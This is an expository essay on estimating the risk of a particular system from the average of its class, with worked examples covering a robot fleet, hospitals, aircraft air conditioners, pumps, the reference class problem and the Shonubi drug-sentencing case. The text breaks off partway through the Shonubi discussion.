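# Prior and Posterior Risk Estimates: Using the Average Risk of a Class When Data on the Particular System Are Missing

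## The risk of one system and the average risk of its kind

A prior risk estimate is an estimate of how likely a system is to fail or do harm, based only on what kind of system it is. A posterior risk estimate also uses data on the system itself, such as tests, inspections or an operating history. "System" is meant broadly here. An engineer may need an estimate for a pump, a patient for a hospital, an insurer for a driver, and a regulator for a chemical or an AI model. Often the person who must decide has little or no data on the particular system and uses the average for similar systems instead. Insurers have set their rates this way since the fourteenth century, often with little more than an intuitive guess at how frequent losses would be.

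The risk of a system is the probability that it fails or does harm on one use or in one period of operation. *Surgical*, a worked example for the statistical software BUGS, lists the number of heart operations on babies and the number of deaths at each of twelve hospitals. Its model assumes that every operation at a given hospital carries the same "true" probability of death. That probability is the hospital's **own rate**, the share of operations that would end in death if the hospital kept operating in the same way, on the same sort of patient, for a very long time. Nobody observes the own rate, so parents choosing among the hospitals can see only the raw record, deaths divided by operations. This record can be far from the own rate when the hospital has done few operations.

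Kate Walker, a medical statistician at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), and her colleagues studied when an individual surgeon's record is too short to judge by. In LSHTM's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons*, she says that a cardiac surgeon typically does around 100 operations a year, but a bowel cancer surgeon only around 10. A surgeon with an underlying death rate of 10% has about a 35% chance of completing ten operations without a death, and one with a rate of 5% has about a 60% chance, so a year without deaths does little to tell them apart. Dimick of the University of Michigan and his colleagues looked at hospitals that had reported no deaths for certain operations. The medical news site MDedge reported that these hospitals had done fewer of the operations than others, and that their mortality for pancreatic cancer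 surgery turned out to be higher, at 11.2% against 8.7% elsewhere.

The parents could instead ignore the separate records and use the **class average**, which is the mean of the own rates across all the hospitals in the class. It is also the expected risk of a hospital if they know only that it belongs to the class. (The mean counts each hospital once. Dividing total deaths by total operations gives busy hospitals more weight, so the two figures will differ if busy hospitals are safer than quiet ones.) The **spread** is how much own rates differ between hospitals. It is different from uncertainty about the average, since one can know the average exactly even when the hospitals differ a great deal.

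If the parents have the class average and a short record for one hospital, they should use both. The resulting posterior estimate will usually differ from the class average and from the hospital's own rate.

### A fleet of delivery robots

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A firm runs a large fleet of delivery robots. Of these, 90% are good robots, which fail on 0.1% of their jobs, and 10% are bad robots, which fail on 5%. Nobody can tell them apart by looking. The class average is

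0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%.

No robot in the fleet has this rate, which is about six times the rate of a good robot and less than an eighth of the rate of a bad one. It is still the correct figure for a robot that the firm picks blindly. If the firm makes 10,000 blind picks and sends each robot on one job, it should expect about 59 failures, 9 from the 9,000 or so good robots and 50 from the 1,000 or so bad ones.

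A second fleet, in which every robot fails on exactly 0.59% of its jobs, would have the same class average but no variation between robots. In the first fleet, the standard deviation of the robots' individual failure rates is about 1.5 percentage points, two and a half times the average. When a particular robot in the first fleet fails, the failure is strong evidence about which sort of robot it is, whereas a failure in the second fleet is due to chance and gives the firm no reason to revise its estimate.

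Suppose, then, that a robot from the first fleet fails on its first job. Of the 59 failures that the firm should expect in 10,000 first jobs, 50 come from bad robots, so the chance that this robot is a bad one is 50/59, or about 85%. Bayes' rule puts the same count in general form. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and P(H | D) is its posterior probability given the data. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. With "this robot is bad" as the hypothesis and one failure as the data, the rule gives 0.10 × 0.05 / 0.0059, which is again about 0.85. The firm then estimates the robot's risk on its next job by averaging the two possible failure rates with the new weights, which gives 85% of 5% plus 15% of 0.1%, or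 about 4.3%. This is about seven times the estimate before the failure.

Another robot completes its first hundred jobs without a failure. A good robot has about a 90% chance of doing this (0.999 to the 100th power), and a bad robot has about a 0.6% chance. The same rule lowers the probability that this robot is bad from 10% to about 0.07%, and its estimated risk falls to about 0.10%, almost exactly a good robot's rate.

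| Data on this robot | Chance that it is bad | Estimated risk per job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.59% |
| One job, failed | 85% | 4.3% |
| One job, clean | 9.6% | 0.57% |
| 100 jobs, all clean | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| 101 jobs, one failure | 3.5% | 0.27% |

The table shows that one failure raises the estimate a lot, while one clean job barely lowers it. The reason follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule, which Jaynes (1995) used for problems of this kind in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The prior odds that a robot is bad are 1 to 9. A failure is 50 times as probable from a bad robot as from a good one, so it multiplies the odds by 50. A clean job multiplies them by about 0.95, so it would take about 78 clean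 jobs to cancel one failure.

Some failures are less informative. Jaynes took an example from the statistician I. J. Good in which ten machines make one defective part in six and an eleventh makes one in three. The prior odds that a given box of parts came from the eleventh machine are 1 to 10, close to those for the robots. But a defective part is only twice as probable from that machine as from the others. Finding one raises the estimated defect rate of the box from 18.2% to 19.4%, and an inspector would have to test many parts before the box's own record moved the estimate far from the average.

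### Prior to what?

Jaynes warned against reading "prior" and "posterior" as "earlier" and "later". By prior information he meant everything relevant that a person knows apart from the data under analysis, whenever they learned it. His example was a scientist who has gathered a mass of data and then, before analysing them, learns something surprising that changes how the analysis ought to go. The new information counts as prior information even though the scientist learned it after gathering the data.

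Suppose that after the hundred clean jobs the firm discovers that the robot came from a workshop where half the output is bad. The prior probability that the robot is bad is now 50%, even though the news came after the test. Combined with the hundred clean jobs, this prior gives an estimated risk of about 0.13% instead of 0.10%. The order of the jobs doesn't matter either, as long as each robot's failure rate stays fixed. A robot with one failure in 101 jobs has an estimated risk of 0.27% whether it failed on the first job or the last.

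The class average is itself a posterior estimate from another point of view. The firm did not know by intuition that 10% of its robots were bad. Somebody had to collect records on other robots and revise an earlier and vaguer opinion about the fleet in their light. The figure of 0.59% is posterior to the data on those robots and prior to any data on the next one. As Jaynes put it, "one man's prior probability is another man's posterior probability". Somebody who quotes either kind of estimate should therefore be able to state what information went into it. (The example is generous to the firm in one respect, since it assumes that the records have settled the two failure rates and the share of bad robots beyond doubt. Real records seldom do.)

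### What "the risk of this one robot" can mean

An older dispute concerns whether a single system has a risk at all. Alan Hájek surveys the positions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Interpretations of Probability* (2002).

On a **frequency** reading, a probability is the share of cases in some class in which the event occurs. The figure of 0.59% then describes the fleet. A robot's own rate is also a frequency, over the long sequence of its own jobs. But the next job is a single case, so its frequency of failure can only be 1 or 0. Richard von Mises, who built the most elaborate theory of this type, accepted the consequence: "We can say nothing about the probability of death of an individual". His theory assumes an infinite sequence of cases, which no robot or population can produce. A frequency also depends on the class in which the cases are counted, and any system belongs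 to many classes.

People often treat the risk for a group as the risk for an individual in it. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of Angelina Jolie, who wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The number appears to come from the website of a genetic testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes, so it was an upper limit for a group.

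On a **propensity** reading, the risk is a physical tendency. Karl Popper at first attributed it to a repeatable set-up, as a tendency to produce a certain long-run frequency, while Ronald Giere allowed a tendency on a single occasion. On this view, a robot with a worn bearing has its own rate before it has done any jobs, and most engineers talk this way. The usual objection is that "propensity" names the property without explaining it, and that in practice one can measure a propensity only by counting failures.

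On the third reading, probability is a **degree of belief**. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, measures it by comparison with an urn. If someone thinks a robot is exactly as likely to fail as a ball drawn at random from 10,000 is to be one of the 59 red ones, the robot's risk for that person is 0.59%. Lindley summarises the arguments of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage that such numbers must obey the ordinary rules of probability. One argument is that a person whose odds break the rules can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. On this reading, people with different information about the same robot can legitimately put its risk at 0.59%, 4.3% or 0.10%.

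De Finetti showed that degrees of belief are tied to frequencies more closely than one would think. If an observer considers the order of a robot's successes and failures irrelevant, then to be consistent she must also believe that the robot has some long-run failure rate, and she must adopt that rate as her own probability of failure if she learns it. For estimating risk, it is therefore mostly enough to treat the system's own rate as a frequency or propensity, which is usually unknown, and the prior and posterior estimates as degrees of belief about what the system will do.

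Estimating a system's own failure rate requires that rate to be reasonably stable. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who grows more confident with each examination he passes and less confident with each he fails. In a simple model, Karl's long-run failure rate could end up anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on his early results, so there is no fixed rate to discover in advance. A robot that wears out or a system that learns from its mistakes raises a similar difficulty.

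One can check risk estimates only by comparing many of them with their outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a large number of days and the forecasts are calibrated, it should rain on about 30% of those days. The firm's estimate of 0.59% for every robot is calibrated over the whole fleet, but it is far too low for the robots that broke down on their first job, which will go on to fail at a rate of about 4.3%. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015) describes a real example of this problem. Hospital Compare, a US government website, gave average risk estimates for small hospitals that treat heart attacks. No single hospital had enough data to contradict its estimate, but the small hospitals taken together had death rates well above the national average.

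Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information, and both are calibrated on every subset of cases they can select using it, their forecasts must agree in the long run. Real records are much too short to guarantee this agreement. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 statistical models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the training data. They then applied all the models to the same 100 patients. On average, the models separated malignant from benign tumours well. But for a single patient, the middle 95% of the estimates covered 39 percentage points on average, even when each model was trained on 10,000 synthetic patient records, and for one patient they covered 99. Barreñada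 and colleagues still think such models are worth using, because decisions based on them can improve results for patients as a whole, but they want doctors to treat the number as an uncertain estimate for a group and discuss it with the patient in those terms.

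## Why the average can stand in for missing data, and what it hides

The class average of 0.59% is the right estimate for a robot that the delivery firm picks blindly from its mixed fleet, if the firm knows nothing that distinguishes it from the others.

Statisticians call this condition **exchangeability**. Robots are exchangeable for an observer if her probabilities would stay the same when any of the robots swapped places. For example, she must consider robot A failing and robot B succeeding exactly as probable as B failing and A succeeding. De Finetti required this of the successive jobs of one robot, and here it applies to the members of a fleet. Exchangeable robots need not be alike. The observer may know that a tenth of them are bad, as long as she has no idea which ones. If she hears a grinding noise from one robot, it stops being exchangeable with the rest for her, although nothing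 about the fleet has changed.

The argument from exchangeability to the average has three steps. Write θ for the own rate of the robot that the firm has picked.

1. If the firm knew θ, its probability of a failure on the next job would be θ.
2. The firm doesn't know θ, but exchangeability makes the robot equally likely to be any member of the fleet. So θ has a 90% chance of being 0.1% and a 10% chance of being 5%.
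3. By the law of total expectation, the probability of a failure is the average of the probabilities that the firm would hold if it knew θ, weighted by the chance of each value:

P(failure) = E[P(failure | θ)] = E[θ] = 0.59%.

Only the mean of θ appears in the last line. The result would be the same for a fleet in which every robot fails on 0.59% of its jobs, or one in which 0.59% of the robots always fail and the rest never do. A customer who will use one robot once therefore needs to know only the mean. If a failure costs her $1,000, her expected loss is $5.90 in all three fleets. Uncertainty about the average doesn't change the result either, as long as the expected average is the same. If the firm thought the fleet's average equally likely to be 0.40% or 0.78%, its probability of failure on one job would still be 0.59%.

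The average is also the best single guess at the robot's own rate, if "best" means the smallest expected squared error. For any guess a,

E[(θ − a)²] = Var(θ) + (E[θ] − a)².

The variance of θ does not depend on the guess, and the second term is zero when a equals the mean, so the mean minimizes expected squared error. This result depends on the choice of squared error. A firm that guessed 0.1% for every robot would be exactly right for 90% of them. Its expected squared error would be only about 11% larger than with the average, and its expected absolute error would be smaller, at 0.49 percentage points against 0.88. But it would predict 10 failures in 10,000 first jobs when it should expect 59. Absolute error is also a poor way to score a forecast of a single job, because the forecaster would do best by giving every robot a 0% chance of failure, whereas under squared error she does best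 by stating her actual probability.

The average is also calibrated over the whole fleet, but it can still be wrong for an easily identifiable group, as it was for small hospitals on Hospital Compare.

### Direct inference

Philosophers often defend the use of the average by appealing to **direct inference**, the principle that if a known share of a class has some property, one has a reason to take that share as the probability that a particular member has it. If 0.59% of the fleet's jobs end in failure and the next delivery is one of the fleet's jobs, the principle supports a 0.59% probability that the delivery will fail. Further information can defeat this reason, so the principle comes with conditions.

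Using a class's average risk for an individual requires knowing that the individual belongs to the class and knowing the frequency with some precision. A failure rate known only to lie between 0% and 100% is useless. The class must also be a reasonable one. Any robot can be grouped with all the robots that failed last week, and nearly every member of that class failed last week, but this is no evidence that the robot itself did. Finally, there must be no known, different frequency for a narrower relevant class that includes the individual. If the firm learns that the robot came from a workshop where half the output is bad, the fleet's average no longer applies. Most writers on direct inference follow Hans Reichenbach, who advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

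In simple cases, exchangeability is enough to derive the principle. Suppose the firm knows that exactly 59 of 10,000 first jobs failed but has lost the list of which ones. The firm's failure probabilities for the 10,000 jobs must add up to 59, because their sum is the expected number of failures. Exchangeability makes these probabilities equal, so each is 59/10,000. On this view, direct inference works because the observer cannot tell the members apart, and the conditions above are ways of checking that she can't.

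Henry Kyburg, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, thought direct inference was more basic than Bayesian inference. His paper *The Basic Bayesian Blunder* argues that the Bayesian principles people use to reason from data back to hypotheses are inconsistent with direct inference. He would keep direct inference and accept Bayesian methods only where they fit within it. Both sides can accept the robot calculation because the firm's prior probability of 10% that a robot is bad is a known frequency. The disagreement matters when nobody has counted the bad robots and the 10% is somebody's opinion. A Bayesian can still use that number, but Kyburg would want to know what frequency it is based on.

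### One job and many jobs

The average is no longer enough when the same robot does more than one job. Whatever the robot's own rate is, it carries that rate from the first job to the second. The probability that it fails on both is the average of θ², which is larger than the square of the average:

P(two failures in two jobs) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

For the mixed fleet this is 0.90 × 0.001² + 0.10 × 0.05² = 0.000251. Squaring the average gives only 0.000035, so a firm that treated the two jobs as independent would underestimate the chance of a double failure by a factor of about seven. Almost all the difference comes from the bad robots.

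Treating failures as independent would be a good assumption if the firm picked a robot at random for each job. After a robot fails, the chance of a second failure is about 4.3% if the firm sends the same robot out again, and 0.59% if it sends another from the fleet as a backup.

The following table compares one robot doing 100 jobs with 100 different robots doing one job each.

| Outcome | Same robot every time | A new blind pick every time |
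|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 100 jobs | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Failure on the first job | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| Failures on both of the first two jobs | 0.025% | 0.0035% |
| No failure in 100 jobs | 81% | 55% |
| Three or more failures in 100 jobs | 8.8% | 2.2% |

The expected number of failures is the same in both columns, but with a single robot the failures are concentrated in the cases where the firm has picked a bad one. A customer who bought one robot and reasoned from the average alone would underestimate both her chance of no failures and her chance of repeated failures. To estimate both correctly, she needs to know how the risk varies across robots as well as its average.

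Uncertainty about the average also matters when there are many jobs, although it made no difference for one. If the firm has underestimated the fleet's average risk, it has made the same mistake about every robot, and sending out different ones will not cancel it.

### Why survivors look safer

Now suppose the firm scraps every robot at its first failure. Bad robots fail sooner, so they make up a shrinking share of those still working. The average risk of the surviving robots therefore falls, even though no individual robot becomes safer. It is 0.59% at the start, 0.41% after ten jobs each, 0.29% after twenty and 0.14% after fifty.

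The survivors' average of 0.14% is a good estimate of a robot's risk if the firm knows only that the robot has survived fifty jobs. But the firm would be wrong to conclude that use improves robots, or to apply this average to new ones, whose risk is about four times as high.

The general account comes from Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, written at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. They work with the hazard rate, which is the rate at which the members of a group that have survived to a given age die or fail at that age. Take a group with two subgroups whose hazard rates are μ₁ and μ₂, and let π(x) be the share of the survivors at age x who belong to the first. The hazard rate of the whole group is then

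μ(x) = π(x) μ₁(x) + [1 − π(x)] μ₂(x).

The group's death rate, μ, changes even if the subgroups' rates, μ₁ and μ₂, stay constant, because the mix of survivors, π, changes. In the simplest example, 80% of the group is frail and the rest is robust, with constant death rates of 0.06 and 0.01 respectively. The group's rate starts at 0.05. By age 75, only about 9% of the survivors are frail, and the group's rate has dropped to about 0.014.

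Differentiating the formula shows that, when the two rates are constant, μ falls at a speed of π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₂)², which is the variance of the hazard rates among the survivors. This variance also raises the chance of a double failure.

Vaupel and Yashin list many cases where the average risk of a class could mislead. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each of them may be gradually reforming, or some may have reformed by the time of release while the others never will, with a constant risk in each group. Similarly, the failure rate of a type of device may follow a "bathtub curve", falling at first, staying level and then rising with wear. The early fall may come from a defective batch that breaks quickly, while the sound devices wear out steadily from the day they enter service.

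For the same reason, better medicine can appear to make a group's health worse. In another of their examples, half of a group is frail and half robust, and better medicine halves everyone's mortality before the age of 24. More of the frail then reach 24, so the group's death rate just after that age is about a tenth higher than it would have been, even though nobody's own risk at that age has gone up. Randomised trials can be affected too. If a treatment gives frail patients a constant benefit and does nothing for the robust, its measured effect will shrink over time as the frail die in both arms of the trial.

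Sometimes the effect is too small to matter because the members' known characteristics already account for most of the differences between them. Vaupel and Yashin suggest suspecting a hidden mixture when the population follows a different pattern from the one implied by theory or evidence about individuals.

### The air conditioners of the Boeing 720

The best-known real case is the statistician Frank Proschan's *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted 2000). Proschan examined the times between successive failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of 13 Boeing 720 jets. The 213 pooled intervals seemed to show a decreasing failure rate, meaning that the longer a system had run since its last repair, the less likely it seemed to fail in the next hour. Mechanical equipment that wears should not behave this way.

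*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes how Proschan resolved the puzzle. He tested each system for a trend in its intervals, combined the results and found no significant trend. He then used a similar test to check whether the failure rate changed with the time since the last repair, and concluded that the intervals for each aircraft fitted an exponential distribution, which results when the chance of failure in the next hour stays the same however long the system has been running. But he allowed that "to each plane may correspond a different failure rate". He had proved with Richard Barlow and Albert Marshall that a mixture of exponential distributions with different rates always has a decreasing failure rate. He tested the pooled intervals against the hypothesis that all the aircraft shared one constant rate and obtained a p-value of 0.007. If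 the hypothesis were true, a fall in the failure rate this strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

Lindqvist (2005), in *Lecture Week 10 Supplement*, reproduces some of the raw intervals. Lindqvist counts an aircraft as a new system after a major overhaul, which gives 17 systems on the 13 aircraft. *On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020) lists the intervals for one more aircraft, plane 7912. The averages below are calculated from these two lists.

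| System | Intervals recorded | Mean flying hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Plane 7907 | 6 | 82 |
| Plane 7908, before overhaul | 13 | 142 |
| Plane 7908, after overhaul | 10 | 35 |
| Plane 7909, before overhaul | 24 | 71 |
| Plane 7909, after overhaul | 5 | 143 |
| Plane 7912 | 30 | 60 |

Before its overhaul, the system on plane 7908 ran for more than 100 hours between failures six times out of 13. After the overhaul, it never ran for more than 67. If a mechanic pooled the two records, every interval longer than 100 hours would come from before the overhaul. The pooled failure rate would appear to fall with running time because the less reliable, post-overhaul intervals would all have ended by then.

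These are raw means, and some are very rough. With only five intervals, the standard error is about 45% of the mean. Even so, a difference as large as the one on plane 7908 would be unusual if the two systems had the same rate. The difference also shows that the same aircraft may not have the same risk after someone has taken its equipment apart.

Each aircraft's failure rate may not have been constant. The 2020 paper tested plane 7912's intervals against an exponential distribution and found no significant departure (p = 0.56). But this test uses only the lengths of the intervals, not their order, so it cannot detect gradual deterioration. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026) plotted the failures of all 13 aircraft in sequence. The failures of plane 7912 seem to get closer together over time, and those of plane 7913 farther apart. Opposite trends can cancel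 in a combined test like Proschan's. However, a few of the 13 aircraft would probably appear to have a trend just by chance. Proschan's main result, that the aircraft differed and that pooling them was misleading, does not depend on every rate being perfectly constant.

Proschan could separate the aircraft because each had failed several times. A University of Surrey blog post, *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), proposes applying his result to crystals forming in small droplets. The droplets look identical, but some may contain a speck of dirt that speeds up crystallization. If each droplet's waiting time is exponential, any differences between droplets will make the pooled distribution bend upwards from an exponential curve, and a simple plot is enough to check for this.

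This check relies on already knowing that each droplet's own waiting times are exponential. Otherwise, a falling rate in the pool could come from a mixture or from members that really improve. When each member fails only once, its record alone is not enough to tell which. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) analyses one such case, disk drives at the cloud storage company Backblaze, where the records contain one failure per drive and never its mechanism. Pooling drive models with different constant rates produces an apparent "infant mortality", a high early failure rate that no individual drive has. The study therefore separates the drive models before interpreting how failure changes with age. This removes the differences between models, but drives of the same model can still differ.

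### When the substitution is valid

The class average is a sound substitute for data on a particular system under the following conditions.

1. The person making the estimate knows that the system belongs to the class, and she did not choose the class to get a particular answer.
2. She knows nothing else that bears on how the system's risk compares with that of other members. This includes how the system came to her attention and why there are no data on it.
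3. The records behind the average represent the whole class and are extensive enough to fix the average reasonably well. Records of survivors alone will make a class of new systems look too safe.
4. The average describes systems of the same age, in the same conditions of use, as the one she is judging. If own rates drift, an average from last year may be wrong for every member today.
5. Her decision depends only on the next use or on the expected number of failures. If it depends on the chance of a long clean run, or of several failures by the same system, she needs the spread too.

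## Choosing the class to average over

Using a class average requires choosing a class, and every system belongs to many. A delivery robot, for example, belongs to the classes of robots from the same firm, products of the same workshop and machines working in rainy cities. These classes can have very different failure rates. Philosophers call the question of which rate to use the **reference class problem**.

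In *The Logic of Chance*, the English logician John Venn considered the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. An insurer could count Smith among Englishmen of fifty or among people with consumption, and these groups die at different rates. Venn pointed out that any individual has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes observable in it", and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes.

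Hans Reichenbach named the reference class problem. His rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics works well when one class is part of another, as one workshop's robots are part of the fleet.

The rule doesn't help when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose robots from one workshop fail on 2% of their jobs, robots in rainy cities fail on 4%, and the firm must estimate the failure rate of a robot from that workshop working in a rainy city. The two averages don't determine the rate for robots in both classes. The workshop may seal its motors unusually well, so that rain hardly matters, or unusually badly, so that rain matters more than usual. On Reichenbach's view, the firm can't draw a conclusion until it has collected records on robots that belong to both classes.

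It is also unclear how reliable the statistics have to be. Each extra detail used to define the class makes its members more similar to the robot but leaves fewer records. If the firm uses every detail, the class contains only the robot, which has no record.

### A problem for every reading of probability

The problem affects the frequency reading of probability because a frequency always has to be counted in some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other readings have their own versions of it.

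On the propensity reading, the risk depends on the set-up, and a robot's next job is an instance of many set-ups, such as "a delivery by this model" and "a delivery by this model in heavy rain with a worn bearing". On the classical reading, probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, so someone has to decide how to split the possibilities into cases. On the logical reading, probability is how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis, so it changes with the evidence.

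A person who treats probability as degree of belief can avoid the problem of choosing a class if her beliefs only have to be consistent. But then she can ignore failure records. Once she agrees to match her beliefs to known frequencies, she has to decide which ones. Hájek calls the versions of this view that avoid the problem "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide decisions.

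The best reply is Hájek's own, that conditional probabilities should come first, so that every probability is the probability of one thing given another. Textbooks usually start instead with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as P(A and B) / P(B). In the robot example, the probability of failure is 0.59% given that the robot comes from the fleet, and 2.55% given that it comes from a workshop where half the output is bad. Both statements are true, and no further fact makes one of these figures the robot's "real" probability of failure.

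This explains how one robot can have several probabilities of failure, but the firm still needs a single number to decide whether to send the robot out. Hájek concedes that his reply leaves this practical question open. The natural answer is to condition on everything the firm knows about the robot, but the firm will rarely have records of other robots with exactly those features. It must then judge which features to ignore, which amounts to choosing a class.

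### Broad or narrow

Suppose a factory has to estimate the risk that a new pump will fail within a year. It has records on 10,000 pumps, of which 20 are the same model and do the same work as the new one.

| Class | Pumps | Failures in a year | Failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pumps | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Same model, same work | 20 | 1 | 5% | 4.9 percentage points |

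The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the typical error due to chance in a rate p estimated from n pumps. The factory knows the broad class's rate precisely, but that rate may be wrong for this kind of pump. The narrow class is a better match, but its rate is based on a single failure.

Suppose the narrow class's long-run rate really is 5%. The broad figure of 1% is then wrong by 4 percentage points. But a record of only 20 pumps has a typical error of 4.9 points. It would contain no failures 36% of the time, giving an estimate of 0%, and two or more failures 26% of the time, giving an estimate of at least 10%. Judged by expected squared error, the broad class's average is therefore the better estimate, even though it describes the wrong class. The same is true whenever the narrow class's actual rate lies between about 0.15% and 6.5%. With a rate of 5%, the factory would need records on about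 30 pumps of this kind before the narrow average became the better of the two. (Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If an unexpected failure would be a disaster, the factory may prefer the estimate that errs on the high side.)

The factory cannot run this comparison directly, because it doesn't know the narrow class's actual rate. It can calculate how likely a record at least this bad would be if these pumps had the same risk as the rest. At a rate of 1%, a group of 20 pumps has an 18% chance of at least one failure, so the record is only weak evidence that this model is worse. If 50 such groups all had this same risk, an engineer should expect about nine of them to show a failure rate of 5% or more.

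The factory can also combine the two rates, giving the narrow one more weight as its record grows, instead of choosing between them.

### Choosing a class as statisticians choose a model

In court, both sides have a reason to look for a class that favors them. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants her risk before the spill to look low, so she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant wants it to look high, and points out that she smokes or takes hormone supplements. A jury can easily reject a class like "women who own blue handbags, like sushi, and drive a red sedan", but lawyers know this and will only offer plausible ones.

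Cheng, a law professor, proposes treating the choice of class as a problem of **model selection**. Suppose a statistician wants to predict students' grades from their hours of study. A complicated curve can pass closer to the data points than a straight line, but some of its bends will follow random noise. This is overfitting, and it makes the curve worse at predicting new students' grades. Cheng argues that too narrow a class is overfitted in the same way, while too broad a class ignores useful information. Statisticians have criteria that balance fit against complexity, and a court could use them to compare the classes the two sides propose.

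The pump example shows how this could work. The factory compares a model with one failure rate for all 10,000 pumps with a model that gives the 20 similar pumps a rate of their own. One common criterion, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of rates that the model estimates and L is the probability of the records under the best-fitting rates. The model with the lower score wins. The second rate therefore has to raise 2 ln L by more than 2 to be worth including. Another criterion, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), replaces the 2k with k ln n, where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, the second rate has to raise 2 ln L by more than 9.2.

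The following table applies both criteria to three possible records. In each, 100 of the 10,000 pumps failed.

| Failures in the narrow class | Increase in 2 ln L from a separate rate | Choice under AIC | Choice under BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 1.7 | Broad | Broad |
| 2 of 20 | 5.8 | Narrow | Broad |
| 10 of 200 | 17.2 | Narrow | Narrow |

The narrow class has a 5% failure rate in both the first and last rows, but by both criteria it is acceptable with 200 pumps and not with 20. The criteria make Reichenbach's demand for "reliable" statistics more exact.

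In the middle row the two criteria disagree, so someone still has to choose between them. Statisticians designed AIC mainly for predicting new cases and BIC for identifying the correct model among the candidates. A lawyer could argue for whichever criterion gives the answer she wants, but she would have much less freedom than if she could choose any class.

Cheng calls his solution practical and accepts that nobody knows how to find the single best model. He thinks courts don't need to find it, because they only have to decide which side's class is better. But if both sides choose classes that favour their own case, the better one may still be bad. Another problem is that the criteria penalise a model for the number of rates it estimates, but not for the number of other classes the expert tried first. An expert who searches through 50 groups of pumps has a good chance of finding one that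 passes the test by luck.

The philosopher James Franklin has suggested a related rule, that the ideal class consists of all the cases that share every relevant feature with the one being judged. A feature is relevant if the outcome varies with it, as a house's price varies with its number of bathrooms but not with its owner's eye colour. Like Cheng's method, this rule can only use features that somebody has recorded.

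These methods identify the class that predicts best on average, but a court or a factory may have only one case to decide. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual. An engineer can check two conflicting models against a year's results for thousands of pumps, but whether one pump fails reveals little about which model was right.

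Predictions can also look accurate for every class we have checked and still be wrong for narrower ones. Suppose a factory has equal numbers of old and new pumps, half of each at site A and half at site B. New pumps at A and old pumps at B fail at a rate of 15%, and the others fail at 5%. An estimate of 10% for every pump is correct on average for old pumps, new pumps, site A and site B, but wrong for every combination of age and site. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, raises this sort of difficulty for risk scores applied to people. Some writers on fairness hold that a score calibrated within each group "means the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu replies that people belong to many groups at once, so calibration within a few of them does not guarantee this.

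### United States v. Shonubi

Legal theorists have discussed the problem largely through one drug case. On December 10, 1991, customs officers at Kennedy Airport in New York stopped Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian toll collector who had flown in from Lagos by way of Amsterdam. Over two days he passed 103 balloons of heroin. A chemist tested four of them, chosen at random, and multiplied their average content by 103 to get a total of 427.4 grams. Shonubi's passport and work records revealed seven earlier trips, and the courts accepted that he had smuggled heroin on each of them, but nobody had weighed those loads.

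The missing weights mattered because federal sentencing guidelines tied the sentence to the total quantity. For someone with Shonubi's criminal history, 427.4 grams meant 78 to 97 months in prison, while 3 kilograms meant at least 151. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, assumed that all eight loads were the same size, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months. In 1993 the appeals court rejected this calculation and asked for "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

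The government then tried a different class. Its expert, David Boyum, obtained records of 117 Nigerian heroin swallowers caught at the airport between Shonubi's first and last trips (Weinstein 1995, *United States v. Shonubi*). Their loads ranged from 42 to 1,225 grams, with a mean of 432. Boyum had a computer pick seven of these loads at random and add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. The total was more than 2,090 grams in 99% of the runs, and the government concluded that there was a 99% chance that Shonubi had carried at least this much on his seven earlier trips.

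Michael Finkelstein, the defence's expert, accepted the arithmetic but not its application to Shonubi. The records covered different smugglers and didn't show how one smuggler's loads changed over his career. A beginner might start with smaller loads and carry more later. The defence also argued that smugglers with large loads are more likely to be caught, so the average for those arrested would overstate the average for all smugglers. If the chance of arrest rose in proportion to the load, the counts in Boyum's table would imply an average of about 350 grams for all smugglers, instead of 432.

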